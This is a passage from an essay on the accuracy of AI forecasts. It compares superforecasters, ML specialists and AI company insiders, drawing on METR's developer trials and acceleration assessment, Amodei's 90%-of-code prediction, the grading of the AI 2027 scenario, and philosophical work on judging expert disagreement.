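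This makes the official score a poor measure of who understood AI. The researchers' survey had the opposite weakness, since it left "famous" open to interpretation. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a better approach for future comparisons. Epoch lists unsolved problems, with mathematicians' opinions of each one's importance, and records which ones AI solves. AI had already made significant contributions to research by July 2026, but without such a list nobody can say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. A forecaster could predict the share of problems at each level of importance that AI will solve by a given date.

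### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

Specialists have also been much too optimistic. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR tested whether AI tools helped 16 experienced programmers work on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Most of the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

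In a study of programmers, machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Technical knowledge gave the machine-learning experts no advantage over the economists. Experience did not help much either, since the programmers had expected to save 24% and still believed afterwards that they had saved about 20%.

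The trial was small, and its result applies to people who knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little to what they knew. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI's effect on programmers' speed had probably changed. Returning programmers now seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many programmers also kept out of the trial tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true time saving may have been larger.

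The experts may therefore have been right about the direction but too early, as Geoffrey Hinton was about AI reading medical scans. They were predicting how useful AI would be to particular people in particular jobs. In the same period, models improved on programming benchmarks about as fast as the AI Digest's readers expected, but someone who predicted those scores perfectly could still have been wrong about the trial.

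### Where the specialists' lead comes from

AI specialists have usually been less wrong than superforecasters about benchmark scores. This may be because they understand how models work, because they hear about new results sooner, or because they tend to expect fast progress whatever the evidence.

On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, computer scientists forecast AI much as economists and policy researchers do, which suggests that understanding models is not the main influence on their forecasts. The organisers made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. If two groups have the same median forecast, those medians will prove equally accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar backgrounds, in the same organisations and with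 the same data, often reach very different conclusions. However, the organisers did not select the panel's experts for their mechanistic understanding, so the results don't show what a good theory of neural networks might add to ordinary technical training.

A general expectation of fast progress would be enough to explain the experts' lead in the 2022 tournament. Someone who knew nothing about AI but gave each of the four outcomes a 30% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.49, better than the experts' 0.58. The experts' mistakes about hydrogen and carbon capture also fit this explanation. But it doesn't explain why superforecasters expected AI to beat their record on ForecastBench sooner than the experts did, or why the AI Digest readers who expected the fastest progress had no advantage over the others.

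Following the field closely is the explanation that best fits the evidence. It explains the effect of the o3 announcement and why some well-informed people outside machine-learning research forecast so well. Todd is not a machine-learning researcher, yet he beat the median expert on several of the panel's questions. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. Following the field closely would also explain the superforecasters' confidence about ForecastBench, a test they have good reason to know well.

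A small study that METR published in 2025 supports the same conclusion. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, while ten superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups were asked to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on projects lasting a month, their medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. With only 18 participants, the study weakly suggests that the groups drew similar conclusions about the speed of progress from the same evidence, and had disagreed mostly about whether such evidence would appear.

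Better data could help distinguish between these explanations. To measure the effect of news, researchers could give half of a group of superforecasters a short briefing on the latest results before they answer. If the briefed half matched the specialists, closer attention to the news would explain most of the specialists' lead. To measure the effect of general optimism, researchers would need questions on which AI might easily do either better or worse than expected, such as household robotics or the time AI saves at work. Forecasters who merely expect fast progress would do well on some of these questions and badly on others, while those with real insight would give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't.

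Testing whether understanding how models work improves forecasts requires a different kind of question. Two tasks can look equally hard to an outsider when a specialist has a reason, based on how a model was trained, to expect failure on one of them. Interpretability researchers, other machine-learning specialists and superforecasters could read the same information about earlier models, then predict which task a new model will fail before its release. If the interpretability researchers were consistently the most accurate, that would be direct evidence that mechanistic understanding helps.

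The panel can answer some of this as its questions come due. In June 2026 it published new answers to one of its earliest questions, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and such repeats can show which groups react to news sooner. But a reliable comparison needs many questions. Suppose that specialists' Brier scores are better by 0.02 on average, and that the difference between the groups varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. For the average difference to be twice its standard error, the number of independent questions must be:

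n = (2 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 225

The panel's first three surveys had a total of 18 questions, several of which will not have answers until 2030 or 2040. Questions about AI are also far from independent, because one unexpectedly good model can make a dozen forecasts wrong in the same week.

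## Are people inside the leading AI companies better forecasters?

If AI specialists forecast AI well mainly because they learn about developments early, people inside the leading companies should forecast best. They try out models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power their company has bought. But their forecasts can be distorted however much they know, because their salaries and shares depend on what investors, recruits and governments believe about AI, and because many of them took the job already expecting fast progress.

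### What insiders see first

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described an early case of useful private information in a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In 2019 and 2020, he and some colleagues at OpenAI were measuring scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They forecast that the trends would continue for models costing billions, which many people inside and outside the company doubted. After OpenAI published its scaling laws, anyone could make the same forecast.

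Insiders' main advantage now is access to unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. It also rules out an explanation that someone who sees only the released models can argue for, which is that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

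Seeing models early helps most with short-term forecasts. If time horizons double every four months, someone who sees models six months before the public has seen a time horizon 2.8 times as long as the longest one publicly known. That helps a lot in predicting next spring's benchmark scores, but hardly at all in predicting AI capabilities in the 2040s.

A company can also have a model without knowing what it can do. Amodei said in the 2025 interview that developers don't truly know until a million people have used it. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

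### What insiders gain, and who joins

Forecasts of fast progress help a company raise money and hire people who want to work on something historic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that Amodei has an incentive to imply that his predictions are coming true and that AI is advancing quickly.

AI companies can also have reasons to understate their progress, such as avoiding new rules or staying below warning thresholds they have set themselves. A reader who assumed that they always exaggerate would have misread Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, which described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic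 thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's staff read the private version and, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Selection can bias forecasts even when everyone is honest. Suppose half of all well-informed people expect human-level AI in 2040 and half in 2070, only because some are more optimistic about technology than others. Their average forecast is 2055. If the optimists are four times as likely to take a job in the field, four-fifths of its staff will say 2040 and the staff average will be 2046, even though nobody learned anything by joining.

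AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this effect could make published forecasts decades too early. In a collection of past predictions, the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median among other AI researchers. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, apparently by several decades, though these samples were small and hard to classify.

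But a gap between two groups does not show which of them is wrong. AI Impacts accepts that expertise might explain the gaps as well as selection does, and treats the gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection bias. Some people may also join early because they have noticed something true. Anthropic's founders were optimistic about scaling when most specialists were not, and on that point they were right. Selection is a good reason not to count a thousand employees who agree as a thousand separate opinions, but finding out whether they are too optimistic requires checking how their dated predictions turn out.

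### How company leaders' predictions turned out

Ordinary employees seldom publish forecasts, so most of the record comes from the people who run the companies:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Right about programming, doubtful elsewhere |
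| Demis Hassabis, early 2025 | Google DeepMind might solve a Millennium Prize Problem | About mid-2026 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, wrong for the whole industry |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |

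Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has the weakest record of these. In 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than people by the end of 2025. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks this wrong because no system was better than people across all kinds of thinking by then. He had already moved the date to 2026 in November 2024. Such predictions are easy to postpone because there is no agreed test for "smarter". Gizmodo reports that Musk also said AI would "100%" exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, but inside knowledge could not justify that certainty.

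Altman was more careful, saying that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Intelligibberish, *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). The word "may" makes this almost impossible to prove wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that agents for booking trips or ordering food struggled to find users in 2025, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September.

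### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei made his best-known prediction in the same interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. Speaking of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added, less definitely, that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He also said programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

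He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported that the prediction covered 90% of "all the code produced", and on that reading it clearly failed. After six months, journalists at The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but even a large error would leave either figure far below 90%.

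The prediction was more accurate at Anthropic itself, though less accurate than Amodei claimed. In the autumn of 2025 he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said it applied to many teams, but "not uniformly". Greenblatt, who had also talked to Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code engineers added to the company's shared projects. The share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted small, single-use scripts.

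Greenblatt interpreted "three to six months" as about a 65% chance within six months. On the narrower reading, which counts only shared code, that forecast has a squared error of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Greenblatt himself expected the milestone to take 9 to 15 months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had written no code himself for more than two months. However, Cherny leads a programming product, so he is not a typical employee.

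Better evidence came in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public and stated that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September (Ducellier 2026). That was 18 months after Amodei's prediction, and the company may have passed 90% earlier. For this one company, his prediction came true at most a year late.

Even a correct forecast of this number would be a poor guide to productivity. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on planning, checking and meetings. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the same work would take 70% of the time, so the engineer would be only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). In 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of their shared code, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, according to a later Redwood Research post by Greenblatt.

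Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, whereas most other forecasters had been too cautious. He estimated that events leaders placed six months away took between six and 18 months. The forecast about code fits this rule, but Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, and it is much less useful over longer periods. Anthropic predicted that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in about 22 months. Multiplying that by one to three gives a range from early 2027 to the autumn of 2030.

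Greenblatt gave Anthropic's longer forecast about a 6% chance of coming true on time. His main reason was METR's trend, which implied that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take people three hours. Models reached that level in April, so the trend was too slow, though his conclusion may still prove correct.

### A scenario from a former insider

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading a scenario they had helped write. "AI 2027", published in April 2025, describes how AI companies might automate programming, then use AI to speed up their own research, and build superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, so he knew how such a company works but no longer saw its unreleased models.

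The two authors compared each measurable prediction with what happened and expressed the result as a pace, where 100% means exactly on schedule. In February 2026 they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%. The errors went in both directions:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
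| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Highest valuation of an AI company | $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The overall figure depends partly on the method of calculation. The authors averaged within categories first, but when they averaged the individual predictions instead, the pace rose to 75%, or 84% if they took the median. The choice of baseline for time horizons made an even larger difference. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on the originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published every grade in a spreadsheet, so others can redo the grading.

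The scenario places fully automated programming about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, these would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors thought even these dates were too early, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. In February, Kokotajlo's own median for fully automated programming was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

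A scenario that predicted progress a third too fast was still much closer to events than the typical AI researcher's forecast. But most of its predictions that can be graded so far are the less radical ones. The boldest are about what happens once AI does most AI research, and in February the authors judged that AI was speeding up this research less than their scenario had implied.

In November they reversed that judgement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that AI's effect on the pace of research was now five months ahead of "AI 2027". All of them thought that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was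 a report METR had published five days earlier.

### The redacted report

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with the pace before that:

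| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they were confident faster growth in computing power was not the cause. However, much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so how far the result applies to messier work is uncertain. News reports dropped most of these qualifications. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says only that Anthropic is developing its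 systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

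Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimates imply AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This roughly matches crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the low and high ends of METR's range. The lower figure would have surprised few people who follow the subject closely, as Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The case for dramatic change in 2027 therefore depends a good deal on the middle estimate in a wide range.

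Their earlier forecasts also affect how much the report should change anyone's mind. Even the most aggressive, from Kokotajlo's version of their model, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%. By Bayes' rule, evidence raises a 4% chance to 50% only if it is 24 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false (0.96 divided by 0.04). A careful evaluator's report might be that strong, but readers who cannot see the evidence behind it will find it hard to tell. The 4% may also have been far too low to begin with, and the forecasters did start looking for mistakes in their model.

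### What to do with evidence one cannot see

Ignoring hidden evidence altogether would be a mistake. METR's staff had seen the data, and they had recently shown that they were willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the later assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Readers can reasonably give the later conclusion some weight because METR reached it, but less than if other researchers could repeat the analysis.

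The public evidence alone supports some acceleration on benchmarks, though only 1.4 times when all developers are included. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The hidden evidence presumably persuaded METR's staff that the higher figures were nearer the truth.

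Within a week of METR's report, news stories, blog posts and revised forecasts all pointed towards much faster progress. Many of them drew on the same 11 weeks at one company, so their agreement is not additional evidence. Lifland and colleagues also used other methods. One extended employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and gave a date in mid-2028. Another extended Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI had automated, and gave late 2027. This second method still relies on Anthropic, although not on METR.

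Outsiders can also eventually test claims based on hidden evidence. If Anthropic's models are really improving twice as fast as before, the faster progress will have to appear when other people test the models it releases in 2027. A reader who writes down now what those scores should be if the claim is true will learn within months how far to trust the next such report. Congress could find out sooner by subpoenaing Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed with Mowshowitz's support.

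### Interviews, share filings and outside inspections

Company leaders face few consequences for a careless answer in an interview. Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true" and qualified it moments later, but journalists reported the unqualified version. Greenblatt therefore gives little weight to such remarks, but he believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models, because the company has more ways of catching errors in them.

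Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is part of the filing for its first public sale of shares. US law lets investors sue over false statements of important facts in such filings, which makes the 90% figure for September more trustworthy than the same figure in an interview. The risk of being sued adds much less credibility to forecasts, because an honest prediction that fails is not a false statement of fact.

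Companies also write filings for a particular audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic mentioned the danger of human extinction only briefly and tried to sound as normal as possible. Yet he also reads its central business plan as having AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Because investors could sue over what the filing tells them, including this plan suggests that the company's leaders believe their forecast of rapid automation, though sincere forecasts are often wrong.

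Outside inspectors can ask questions that a company would not choose to answer in public, and they don't have to sell shares. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Such an inspection is also most informative about the present. METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but access to a company's data helps much less with bottlenecks that nobody has met yet.

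### Insiders who expected less

Employees of AI companies do not always agree with their employers. Yann LeCun called language models "doomed" while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on its Llama models. He had as much inside knowledge as almost anyone, but he was wrong about what a model could learn from text about a moving table. Greenblatt warns against assuming that most Anthropic employees share the company's official forecast of powerful AI by early 2027.

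Less prominent insiders have also sometimes been more cautious than outside inspectors. Anthropic staff suspected that the August risk report's estimate of how much their work had sped up was too high. METR's staff later calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

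These cases are too few to show whether ordinary employees forecast better than their leaders or well-informed outsiders. The data for a proper test may already exist, because Anthropic gave METR its internal forecasts of how a future model would score. If Anthropic let METR publish such forecasts after the model's release, anyone could compare them with outsiders' predictions from public trends and see how much the private information helped.

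## How should specialists and outsiders weigh each other's judgement?

Until AI companies let outsiders check their internal forecasts, readers have to decide whom to believe before the outcomes are known. A journalist may have to choose between two specialists who contradict each other, and a specialist may have to decide how seriously to take an economist or a superforecaster who has never trained a model. Philosophers and psychologists have studied both problems, mostly in fields other than AI.

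### Choosing between experts without being one

An outsider who hears two experts disagree can try to judge either the issue or the experts. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, philosophers have mostly studied the second approach, because training gives experts a large advantage on the issue itself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence an outsider can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, the opinions of third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

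Outsiders can check some arguments about AI themselves. It takes only multiplication to see that Yann LeCun's formula for compounding errors assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. When the arguments are too technical to check, Goldman suggests watching how each expert responds to the other's objections. In the dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments, for example, the Apple team removed the impossible puzzles that Lawsen had found and answered his point about long answers with new evidence, which is a good sign about both sides. Quick and fluent replies are a much weaker sign, since people can learn to debate well without knowing the subject.

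Counting experts is harder than it looks. Suppose an outsider thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a specialist is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true. One endorsement raises its probability from 50% to 67%. Ten independent endorsements would raise it to 99.9%, but if nine of the ten specialists just repeat what the first one says, it stays at 67%. In general, once expert X has endorsed a claim, an endorsement from expert Y multiplies the odds by:

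P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim false)

If expert Y is as likely to follow expert X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if Y follows X only some of the time. Y's agreement does add evidence if Y reached the conclusion independently, or examined X's reasons and could have rejected them. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group that follows a few leaders. AI researchers read the same papers and often extend the same trend lines, so ten matching forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

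Credentials are also a form of agreement, since they show that established experts approved of someone's work. But they do little to settle disputes about the future of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, yet they disagree sharply about how far language models can go. They won it for their research on neural networks, and there is no comparable prize for accurate forecasts.

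An outsider can often discover a specialist's interests fairly easily. Goldman cites a comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. People at AI companies gain from expectations of fast progress, and critics of AI may have books or newsletters to sell. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to detect, because a second specialist's opinion will have the same bias.

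Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which specialists to trust. Few people can predict the next solar eclipse, but anyone outdoors on the day can check the prediction. An outsider who could not have predicted that an AI system would win a mathematics contest can still find out who did. But most specialists have published few dated forecasts, and those who have correctly predicted test scores a year ahead have not shown that they can predict the 2040s.

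### What a researcher has had the chance to learn

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent their careers on opposite sides of a debate about expert intuition. Kahneman studied its errors, while Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together in 2009, but found that they mostly agreed. They argue that people develop trustworthy intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues.

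Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions, because dangerous infections show early signs, and the nurses see many babies and soon find out which of them are ill. In one study, nurses could recognise these infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. A trader with a feeling about a share price is in a worse position, because any public clue to the future price would already have changed the current price.

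Machine-learning researchers meet the two conditions in some parts of their work:

| Judgement | Are there reliable clues? | When does the researcher find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Why a training run is failing | Usually | Within hours or days |
| Which of two new methods will work better | Sometimes | Within weeks, if someone runs the experiment |
| How the next model will score on a familiar test | Yes, while the trend lasts | Within months |
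| When AI will do most office work | Nobody knows | After decades |

A researcher who makes ten-year forecasts one at a time will see only three results in a thirty-year career, and the field's methods will probably have changed each time. The same researcher may therefore be good at diagnosing training runs but bad at long-range forecasting. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts and bad at noticing fraud. People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill, so a researcher who is rightly sure that a training run is failing may feel just as sure about a forecast for 2045.

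Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Similarly, if the head of a laboratory feels that a method is hopeless and refuses to fund it, the method will produce no results, which will seem to confirm the feeling. This may have happened to neural networks in the decades when few people would pay for large experiments.

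Where clues are weak, simple formulas usually do at least as well as people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and about equally accurate in 65, and the professionals were more accurate in only eight. Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency, since a person given the same case twice may reach different conclusions. This may help explain why extending a trend line has beaten many human forecasts of AI. But a formula works only while conditions stay roughly the same, and someone has to notice when they change. A specialist who knows that companies are about to run short of chips or training data may have good reason to override the trend.

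### Whose field is the future of AI?

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne believes trespassing is common because many questions are "hybridized", meaning a good answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field.

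Most important questions about the future of AI draw on several fields. To predict whether AI will do most of the work of accountants by 2035, a forecaster needs to know about chip factories, accounting law and labour markets as well as language models. Hardly anyone is an expert in all of these, so almost everyone who answers is making some judgements outside their expertise. Whether next year's models will pass an accountancy exam is much closer to a pure machine-learning question.

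Ballantyne argues that people who realise they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have a good defence. He considers three possible defences:

- The other field has no relevant evidence. Some AI researchers take this view of economic history, on the grounds that no earlier machine could do everything a worker does. They may be right, but they would need to know the history quite well to be sure.
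- The trespasser's own evidence settles the question. If it did, people in the other fields would probably have stopped arguing.
- The trespasser's skills work in the other field too. Superforecasters depend on this defence when they answer questions about AI.

Skills do sometimes transfer. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which boys fired an air gun at an underwater target, which was not where it appeared to be because light bends at the surface. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned about the bending of light needed fewer shots to hit it than those who had not. But people whose skills transfer may still lack the other field's evidence. For example, a superforecaster may be very good at adjusting a probability in response to news but not have heard the relevant news.

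Other writers think Ballantyne is too strict. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who decides which group owns a question, and complains that he ignores the benefits of trespassing. This objection is especially strong for AI, because no profession has shown that it can predict AI reliably enough to claim the subject. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but add that they must also know whom to defer to and how. Deferring here means taking other people's opinions very seriously without simply adopting them.

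Ballantyne himself mentions that experts can avoid the problem by making conditional claims. A machine-learning researcher could predict when AI will prepare a company's accounts with fewer errors than a trained accountant, at a given cost. An economist could then predict what would happen to employment if it did. Someone still has to combine the two forecasts, but readers can see which expert made each one and, if the combined forecast fails, who was wrong.

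### Causal models and base rates

Some AI safety researchers give superforecasters' opinions about AI almost no weight. They argue that people should defer only to those who have a good record on the subject itself or who can explain in detail how one event will lead to another. In their experience, superforecasters know little about AI and rely on base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past). For example, a superforecaster may say that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity because no earlier technology has done so. These critics think this is the wrong comparison because AI is more like a new and more intelligent species than a new technology.

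Defenders of superforecasters reply that the future of AI depends on regulation, business and politics as well as what models can do, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these. They also find the critics' argument partly circular, because it dismisses forecasters for not sharing the critics' views on how to reason about AI. A detailed causal story can also be wrong at any step, and people who talk to each other every day tend to settle on the same one.

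The defenders often cite a newspaper column reporting that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who could read classified material, by about 30%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The analysts bet on outcomes in an internal prediction market, while an algorithm combined the superforecasters' individual answers. Small markets tend to do worse than well-combined answers, so the difference in method may explain much of the gap. Analysts also specialise, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many were answering questions about their own specialties.

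*Forecasts are not enough* argues that forecasting and understanding are different skills. Someone who knows no geology can estimate when Chile will next have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more by counting how many it has had in the past century. That estimate will be better than one from a geologist who understands plate movement but doesn't know the dates of past earthquakes. An earthquake insurer should prefer the count, but someone who wants to know what causes earthquakes, or whether anything could make them rarer, should ask the geologist. The example is artificial, since real geologists know the dates too, but the distinction is useful for AI. A trend line may be the best guide to next year's models if companies carry on as before, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a government limited the computing power they could use, because nothing similar happened in the period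 the trend covers.

This argument for listening to specialists holds only if they have causal models, and some people in the field doubt that most do. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant claimed that the median machine-learning researcher has no deep model of why methods work, and estimated that 10% to 20% of researchers have one. On this view, when a training run fails, many researchers just change one setting after another until something helps. Another participant had talked to researchers at ICML, a leading conference, and found that they generally had some reason for expecting their method to work, though not always a convincing one. He suspected that researchers do form causal models but sensibly trust experiments more.

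The two participants also disagreed about an example from reinforcement learning. An update that changes a model too much can ruin what it has learned. TRPO prevents this with a limit derived from mathematical theory, while a later method, PPO, uses a cruder limit and works better. One participant took this as evidence that fast experiments matter more than theory. The other replied that nobody would have invented either method without first understanding that large updates were the problem.

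Both could be right, because they mean different things by "causal model". Knowing that large updates do damage is causal understanding, and it helps an engineer repair a training run, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether AI will be able to manage a hospital in 2035. Even if every researcher had good models of this practical kind, their long-term forecasts might be no better than a well-read outsider's.

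### Researchers who outlasted their doubters

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give a historical reason why deep-learning researchers may take too little notice of outsiders in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* A paper published in 1986 already contained most of the technical ideas behind deep learning, decades before computers were fast enough to show how well those ideas worked. Researchers who kept going were told many times that neural networks could not do something, and then saw them do it. So when someone from another field tells them that AI cannot predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job, they tend to assume that person is another uninformed doubter.

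Researchers could remember doubters as wrong even if the doubters were usually right. Suppose that experts doubt 100 new methods and five succeed anyway. The doubters were right about the other 95, but everyone who now works on the five successful methods remembers the doubters being wrong. Most of the people who worked on the methods that failed have moved on to something else.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the field's central belief encourages overconfidence. Deep-learning researchers have had great success applying the same general methods to one problem after another, and many conclude that any new problem only needs more examples. They may then overlook important differences between problems, such as recognising a face and predicting what a person will do in five years, and treat doctors or social workers mainly as a source of labelled data. Narayanan and Kapoor compare technologists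 who expect AI to make whole professions obsolete to an inventor of the typewriter who expects it to replace writers. Many researchers have also worked on advertising and online recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so they have less experience of the long delay between a good prototype and a product safe enough for a hospital.

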